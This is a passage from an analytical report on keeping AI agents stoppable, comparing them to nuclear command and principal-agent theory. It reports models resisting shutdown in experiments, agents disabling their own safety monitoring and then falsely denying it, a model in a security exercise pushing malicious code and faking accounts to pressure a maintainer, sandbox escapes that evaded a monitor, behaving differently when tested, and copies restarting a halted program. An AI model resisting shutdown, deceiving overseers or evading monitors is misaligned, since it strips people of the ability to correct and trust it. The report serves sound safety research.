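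Harms has accepted much of this criticism. He has also abandoned his mathematical definition of corrigibility, after noticing that a system maximising it could have a reason to make the world as bad as possible. His broader proposal does not depend on that definition, but the error shows how easily a plausible definition can go wrong. When Harms gave an interview in October 2025, researchers had run essentially no experiments on the idea.

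### Agents that are neutral about how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from the possibility that developers will fail to give an agent good goals and also fail to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Both are complicated to teach. For example, the agent would have to learn that it may avoid shutdown by satisfying its user but not by manipulating them. Thornley proposes the simpler approach of training the agent to have preferences between two possible futures only if it runs for the same length of time in both.

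A hypothetical agent cares only about making paperclips. It will make 2 if it is shut down early and 10 if it is shut down late, and both are equally likely. Resisting would cut the chance of early shutdown to 10 percent but use resources that could have made one paperclip. An ordinary agent expects 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 paperclips if it does nothing and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2 if it resists, so it resists. Thornley's agent ignores the change in probabilities and compares futures of equal length. Resisting would leave it with 1 paperclip instead of 2 in the short future and 9 instead of 10 in the long one, so it does not resist, even though its goal is bad.

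This removes the need for exact indifference. If an ordinary agent is exactly indifferent between a short future and a long one, a single extra paperclip in the long one makes the agent prefer it. Thornley's agent would still choose between them at random, however many paperclips anyone added.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train this behaviour by lowering an agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses futures of the same length. Thorstad reports that their agents learned it almost perfectly in gridworlds (small simulated mazes), but objects that the behaviour makes agents less useful. In one maze, pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins. An ordinary agent learns to press it, while a fully neutral one presses it only half the time, however many more coins it could collect.

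Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training. Thornley presents the method as a third line of defence, in case good goals and an aversion to resistance both fail.

### Obedience to what people mean

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, is more confident that ordinary obedience can be trained. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Barak describes systems that follow both the words and the intent of their instructions, apply that intent sensibly to new situations, and report accurately on what they have done. Such systems would not need to love humanity. Barak does not expect perfect guarantees, and compares the task to computer security, where each generation of a product can be safer than the last.

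Barak worries more about partial success than total failure, because a system might seem obedient enough to deploy and then fail in rare situations nobody tested.

Making AI systems completely obedient would create another danger. Governments have sometimes depended on employees who would not go along with an abuse or a mistake, and Barak doubts that governments would willingly deploy an AI that might disobey as Stanislav Petrov did. He suggests that AI systems in government should follow the constitution and other laws first, and that people in charge of high-stakes decisions should not approve them without scrutiny. The first suggestion puts the law above an official's orders, but somebody still has to decide what the system should do when an official claims that an order is lawful.

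### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, puts support for legitimate human oversight ahead of the model's broader ethical judgement. Claude may object openly and decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, try to escape or resist shutdown. If somebody steals the model, it should stop helping the thief but still not resist being shut down. Anthropic gives oversight this priority because training is imperfect and a model could have bad values without knowing it. The company expects to allow more autonomy as trust grows.

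This arrangement separates refusing a task from resisting correction. Claude can refuse to write the Holocaust-denial pamphlet, a refusal that would fail Harms's test, but its developers can still retrain it. Anthropic accepts the drawback that overseers can stop the model even when its judgement is right and theirs is wrong.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* bases the Spec on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. Models should normally treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. OpenAI reasons that more capable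 models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

This is close to Barak's view. It also gives a model more room to misread what people want, so the boundaries and oversight have to catch its mistakes.

### How capable and how correctable current agents are

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length has risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models. It is doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase it roughly tenfold in a year. Most of the tasks involve software.

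These figures strengthen the case for autonomy, because checking every step would waste much of what such agents can do. They also suggest that checking will get harder, because a supervisor with an hour to judge several days' work will probably make more mistakes, which means a higher *e* in the off-switch game. But an agent that fails half the time on its longest tasks can still gain a lot from a competent check.

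Early experiments on shutdown gave alarming but ambiguous results. Thorstad describes one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which thirteen models worked through maths problems and were told partway that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers then found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to comply. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions.

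*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting a stop request into records of unfinished software work. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request was genuine. Across three sets of tasks, they failed to comply with 0.8 to 3.6 percent of genuine requests.

The researchers also ran two of these sets without the signature check. In another test, they hid false stop requests in files and data the models read while working. The table gives the results for one set, Terminal-Bench 2.

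| Model | Did not comply with a stop request, no check | Did not comply, check available | Stopped for a false request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.1% | 26 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 15 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% | 0 of 32 |

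When models could not verify stop requests, those that stopped most readily for their operators were mostly also the easiest for an impostor to stop. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of genuine requests when it could not verify them and none when it could, which suggests it was cautious about their source. A signature check should in principle also help models reject false requests, since a forgery would fail it. The numbers for false requests are rough because each model received only 32 of them, all with the same wording.

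Verification did not ensure compliance. In records of real developers' work, about 61 percent of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models cited unfinished work as their reason. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that told it to stop immediately as a reason to hurry and finish. This behavior is the ordinary form of the problem that Soares and colleagues described, in which pursuing a task competes with accepting an interruption, and it does not resemble a determined attempt to escape.

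A model can also make correction harder without receiving a stop request. In October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Even if the cause was benign, the agents failed to preserve their overseers' ability to correct them, and the false denial made the failure harder to find.

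## How far the nuclear comparison holds for AI

An AI agent is most useful if it keeps working when nobody is watching, and safest if it does only what its operators have authorised. These two goals resemble the "always" and "never" requirements for nuclear weapons. Several writers have compared parts of this problem with nuclear command, civilian control or the principal-agent relationship.

### Existing comparisons

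Feaver and Geers compare nuclear predelegation with the authority to respond to cyber attacks. They find three similarities: attacks are fast, they often surprise the defender, and they involve technology that few political leaders understand. But the victim of a cyber attack often cannot tell who is responsible, and the damage is far smaller than in a nuclear war. They therefore doubt that the always/never dilemma applies to cyber weapons in quite the same way.

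In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) ask how a government could lose the ability to stop a program on computers that AI agents manage, even if every agent stays within its permissions. In *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Maggetti (2026) uses the Soviet false alarm of 1983 to ask when an AI system should distrust the people who direct it.

Other papers start from economics and law. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) treats the operator of an AI system as the principal and the system as the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) adds the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) argues that aligning an AI system's goals with human ones has the same structure as the principal-agent problem.

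The comparison below goes beyond these works by matching AI agents with officers, standing permissions with predelegation, and halt commands with negative control. These matches and the examples with invented numbers are original to this report.

### More like an officer than a warhead

An AI agent is more like the officer than the warhead because it interprets its orders. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction does not specify which platforms the agent may use, when it should consult the user or whether it can pass work to other agents. Eisenhower's drafters left similar gaps when they tried to define an attack. Korinek and Balwit point out that delegation is worthwhile only if the agent has some freedom of action, and that this freedom causes trouble when the agent's goals differ from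 the principal's.

The distinction between ability and authority also carries over to AI. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted.

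AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off, so 9 in 43 is not an estimate for ordinary use. Like the Soviet troops in Cuba, the model had an ability that nobody had authorised it to use, but the model used it. AISI's tests no longer include internet access as standard, which restrains a model as a coded lock restrains a crew, by removing the ability instead of relying on instructions.

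### Standing permissions and predelegation

A user who leaves an AI agent running overnight has to decide in advance what it may do without asking. Eisenhower had to do the same in his instructions to commanders, and he had the same difficulty wording them.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model it had trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, then restored some of it with a monitor that reviews the whole run for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can let it continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs,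 and trained the model to remember them better. Nuclear predelegation differs here, because a commander who forgot its terms could reread them before acting.

A more important difference is that predelegation was mainly for commanders who could not reach the president in time, whereas most AI agents with standing permissions could contact their users. A user can therefore let an agent handle routine steps alone but require it to ask before doing anything irreversible. In most cases, waiting for an answer would cause no serious harm.

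### Halt commands and negative control

A halt command serves negative control because it stops an agent from doing something its operators do not want. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards that begin with keeping models in sealed environments during research. The company's halt system is part of this approach. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system covers every research job that runs a model and stops the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

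The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes the steps:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model under training. If it finds a problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If it does not, the software refuses.

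The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

Control Room works more like a coded lock than like an order to a crew, because it does not need the agent's cooperation. A model that receives a stop request may ignore it, as some did in the ShutdownMod tests, but a job without permission gets no more output. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests, so in nuclear terms it fails safe. A nuclear force that worked this way would give an enemy a reason to attack the control system first, but OpenAI's research jobs are not meant to deter an attack.

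The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor triggers an intervention. In September The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's alerts went to researchers and security engineers, who paused the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Pausing when in doubt favoured "never". But an agent can do a lot in 30 minutes, and stopping it afterwards would not recall a message it had already sent.

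A halted program may also start again. Sahoo and Shenk imagine five AI agents helping to run a government's computers when a lawful order is issued to stop a dangerous program. A scheduling agent classifies the program as critical and creates a standby copy. The order does not cover the copy, because the copy did not exist when the order was issued. Another agent, whose job is to keep services running, then starts the copy. Both agents follow the rules, and neither could have defeated the order alone. Of the 31 possible groups of one or more agents, 10 could restart the program.

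Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a stop holds only if it still works when its own machinery fails, covers later copies and requires proof of where a program came from. These rules would also block some legitimate restarts, so strengthening "never" again weakens "always". They worked through one invented system by hand and ran no experiment, so their result shows how such a failure could happen but not how often it would.

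### What an unnecessary stop costs

Deterrence requires a nuclear force to be able to act after its leaders are dead. Hardly any AI task has a similar requirement. If a false alarm stops an agent that is writing software or analysing data, its operators can usually check what happened and restart it.

Suppose an unnecessary stop costs 1, and letting a harmful action continue costs 1,000. Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful. Stopping is better when

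*p* × 1,000 > (1 − *p*) × 1,

which is true whenever *p* is above about 0.1 percent. An operator in this position should accept many false alarms. If an unnecessary stop costs 200, stopping is better only when *p* is above about 17 percent.

Cyber defence is the clearest case in which stopping can be harmful. Feaver and Geers wrote in 2017 that antivirus companies routinely collected more than 100,000 new samples of malicious code a day, and that an attack often does its damage before a commander can evaluate it. They concluded that defenders would need some automated authority. They were much more cautious about counterattacks, because the defender may not know who is attacking, and blocking malicious code does not require knowing. This distinction resembles their argument that predelegation is easier to justify for air defence than for retaliation.

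The nuclear dilemma applies almost fully to defensive agents. If a defensive agent stops whenever it loses contact with its supervisors, an attacker can disable it by cutting the connection. If it keeps operating, it may continue responding to ordinary traffic that it has mistaken for an attack. The same dilemma applies to any agent whose opponent would benefit from stopping it. An abrupt stop can also be dangerous when an agent runs a power grid or a vehicle, but engineers can often design a safe way for it to shut down.

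Competition gives AI developers a reason to raise the threshold for stopping their agents or to supervise them less. A company that pauses its agents after every doubtful alarm may fall behind one that does not, even if each pause does little harm by itself. But unlike a president who fears a first strike, a developer who waits does not risk losing everything in half an hour. Competitors could also agree on common rules, or governments could impose them, which would reduce the disadvantage of being careful.

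### Retraining instead of punishment

Civilians can choose which officers to promote, and Korinek and Balwit note that military leaders try to inspire their subordinates to share their goals. But nobody can rewrite a general's preferences, whereas developers can at least try to rewrite a model's. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that human agents have values of their own, while an AI system has only the objectives people gave it and comes into conflict with its principal because people cannot specify those objectives completely and correctly.

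In principal-agent terms, retraining can reduce *g*, the agent's gain from shirking. This is a great advantage if it works, but training that penalises visible misconduct may only teach the model to hide it.

Punishment has no clear counterpart in AI. A model has no career or pension to lose. MacArthur's dismissal may have made other officers more cautious, but shutting down one model does not have that effect on others. Retraining would punish only an agent that valued its present goals, and such an agent would have a reason to resist correction. If developers make an agent corrigible, meaning that it does not resist correction, they can therefore no longer deter it by threatening to correct it.

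Without punishment, the agency condition has to rest on something else. Let *h* be the weight the agent gives to following its instructions, which corresponds to an officer's sense of duty, and let *s* be the chance that a forbidden action succeeds. The agent works when

*h* ≥ *s* × *g*.

If *g* is 4 and *h* is 1, the agent works only if *s* is at most 25 percent. Developers can raise *h* or lower *g* through training, and lower *s* by blocking forbidden actions. This arrangement is closer to Huntington's reliance on duty, backed by locks, than to Feaver's theory.

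### Agents that can tell when they are watched

Even without punishment, monitoring matters if the monitor can block what it detects. A forbidden action then succeeds with probability 1 − *d*, where *d* is the detection rate. The agent in the last example works if *d* is at least 75 percent.

If the agent can tell when it is under observation, the detection rate that matters is the one when it believes itself unobserved. Suppose it believes it is watched during 90 percent of its tasks, when the monitor detects 90 percent of forbidden actions. During the other 10 percent it believes itself unobserved, and the monitor detects only 10 percent. The average detection rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent, but the agent works when it believes it is watched and shirks when it does not, so it shirks without being detected in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 percent of all tasks.

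Military inspectors can learn more from a visit that the base doesn't expect. AI models are becoming difficult to surprise in this way. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

If 1,000 such test runs show no misconduct and all of them are informative, the true rate of misconduct is below about 0.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. But if the model suspects a test in 960 of the runs, and those runs are no evidence of what it does in real use, only 40 are informative and the rate could be as high as about 7 percent. This is a pessimistic assumption, because a model that suspects a test can still act as it would otherwise.

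There is some evidence that a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an article on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped what the model did. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the score was high enough to link this awareness to a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Anthropic published little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that models may suspect tests more often than the company believes.

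A model that suspects it is being tested could look safer than it is, but it could also behave worse if it concludes that nobody real can get hurt. AISI tested a version of this idea after the incident with Mythos 5. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A model that suspected a test just as often in real use might behave equally well in both, so the danger lies in a model that can tell them apart. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks anyone is testing or observing it, which would solve the problem if training could ensure it.

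Monitors are also finding it harder to detect misconduct. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can follow a system's conduct and judge from the available evidence whether it is working properly. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

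凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports an AISI test in which researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

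A monitor that also reads a model's written reasoning should do better, but models now need to write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes.

### Copies as independent checks

According to AISI, one advanced AI agent typically monitors another. This resembles a two-person rule, in which the second person helps only if the two people's errors are independent, as the key-holder calculation showed. Two copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to misjudge the same situations.

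Suppose a model used as a monitor misses 10 percent of harmful actions. Two monitors with independent errors would both miss only 1 percent. But suppose that 8 percent of harmful actions fall into a blind spot shared by every copy of the model, and that the copies make their other mistakes independently. Two copies would then both miss just over 8 percent, and a hundred copies would still miss 8 percent.

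Officers also share training, and the military selects them for similar qualities, but they do not have identical brains. The closest nuclear parallel is a faulty part installed in every missile. Sahoo and Shenk group agents by lineage to show which ones might fail together. In their example, the agent that creates the standby copy and the agent that starts it share a lineage, so a single fault in the underlying model might affect both. They do not estimate how likely this is.

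Developers can reduce the problem by using monitors from different model families, giving them different information, or adding simple barriers that do not depend on a model's judgement. But even models from different companies may share some errors if they learned from similar data. One advantage of copies over officers is that a correction to the model reaches all of them.

### Does principal-agent theory fit AI?

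In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson argued that research on principals and agents gives little reason to expect disaster just because agents become more intelligent than the people they serve. People already hire experts who know much more than they do, and economists have not found that these relationships generally collapse.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in 2020 that this research provides little evidence on the question either way. Its models rarely include a principal who is much less capable than the agent. They usually assume that somebody can enforce a contract and that the agent works because the principal pays it. Small changes in these assumptions can also change the results. This seems right. If economists have hardly studied very capable agents with weak principals, the absence of disasters in their models is neither reassuring nor alarming.

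Later work disagrees about which part of the theory applies to AI. LaCroix's 2022 paper emphasises information. In the standard economic theory, a principal who knew everything the agent knew could write a contract that completely controlled the agent, even if their goals conflicted. On this view, alignment is mainly a problem of getting information from the agent to the principal. But developers already have every number inside their models, which is far more than any government knows about its officers, and they still cannot reliably tell what goals a model has because they cannot interpret those numbers well enough.

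Kolt accepts that problems of hidden information, discretion and loyalty arise with AI agents too, but doubts that the usual remedies will work. Incentives, monitoring and enforcement may be ineffective with agents that make decisions people cannot interpret and act at great speed and scale. LaCroix's 2026 paper identifies another difference. In economics, conflicting goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem, whereas with an AI system a badly specified objective can be enough to cause one.

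Korinek and Balwit see less of a gap between the two cases. Economists usually take an agent's goals as given and look for incentives, while AI developers try to create an agent with the right goals. This difference is partly one of degree, because programmers also have to work around systems they cannot fully change, and parents and managers also try to shape other people's goals.

Principal-agent theory is probably most useful for raising questions about hidden conduct and monitoring, and least useful for predicting how an AI agent will respond to incentives. Feaver's version assumes that the military accepts punishment, and applying the theory to AI similarly assumes that the agent cannot defeat efforts to monitor and halt it. For an agent that could, the guardianship dilemma would be a better starting point than Feaver's game.

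### An obedient agent with a bad principal

The discussion so far has treated the agent as the source of danger, but the principal's goals can also cause harm. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a man builds a system that recommends posts to keep people on a social network. The system keeps them there, as he intended, but it also greatly increases political polarisation, and he does not change course.

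Under Feaver's theory, control is working if the agent follows the principal, so an AI system that obeys its operator passes. The theory assumes that the principal has the right to decide, which is easier to defend for an elected government than for whoever operates an AI system. Sahoo and Shenk point out that a faction or a company could keep complete control of a group of AI agents while the lawful authorities had lost it. Testing whether the agents obey their operator would not reveal that loss.

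Nuclear command has some protection against unlawful orders because several people must cooperate to carry them out. In the earlier example, five people who would each refuse a reckless order 20 percent of the time had a 67 percent chance of blocking it. If agents that always obey replace four of them, the chance falls to 20 percent. If copies of one model that refuses 20 percent of such orders replace all five, the chance might also be about 20 percent, because the copies would tend to refuse the same orders.

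Maggetti suggests that AI systems in some settings should have enough autonomy to question or even override human decisions. This could prevent a disaster that begins with human error or malice. But Maggetti recognises that an AI system may also distrust people who are right, and that letting an opaque system override people creates new risks. Refusing is a more modest safeguard than overriding. An AI agent that declines to take part in something unlawful, but lets its overseers stop or retrain it, resembles an officer who refuses an order and accepts a court martial.

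Governments could also give one institution the power to stop a system and another the power to direct it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that was in committee in Congress in September 2026, would let the homeland security secretary order the shutdown of a model after certain incidents. An official with only this power could interrupt useful work for bad reasons, but could not order the model to do anything.

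Retraining gives developers an advantage that civilian leaders lack, but it also makes the problem of a bad principal worse. If an officer refuses an order, the president can dismiss the officer but then has to find another who will comply. Someone who controls an AI system's training could try to remove the disposition to refuse from every copy at once. AI systems that refuse orders can therefore protect the public only if people other than the developers have a say in how those systems may be retrained.
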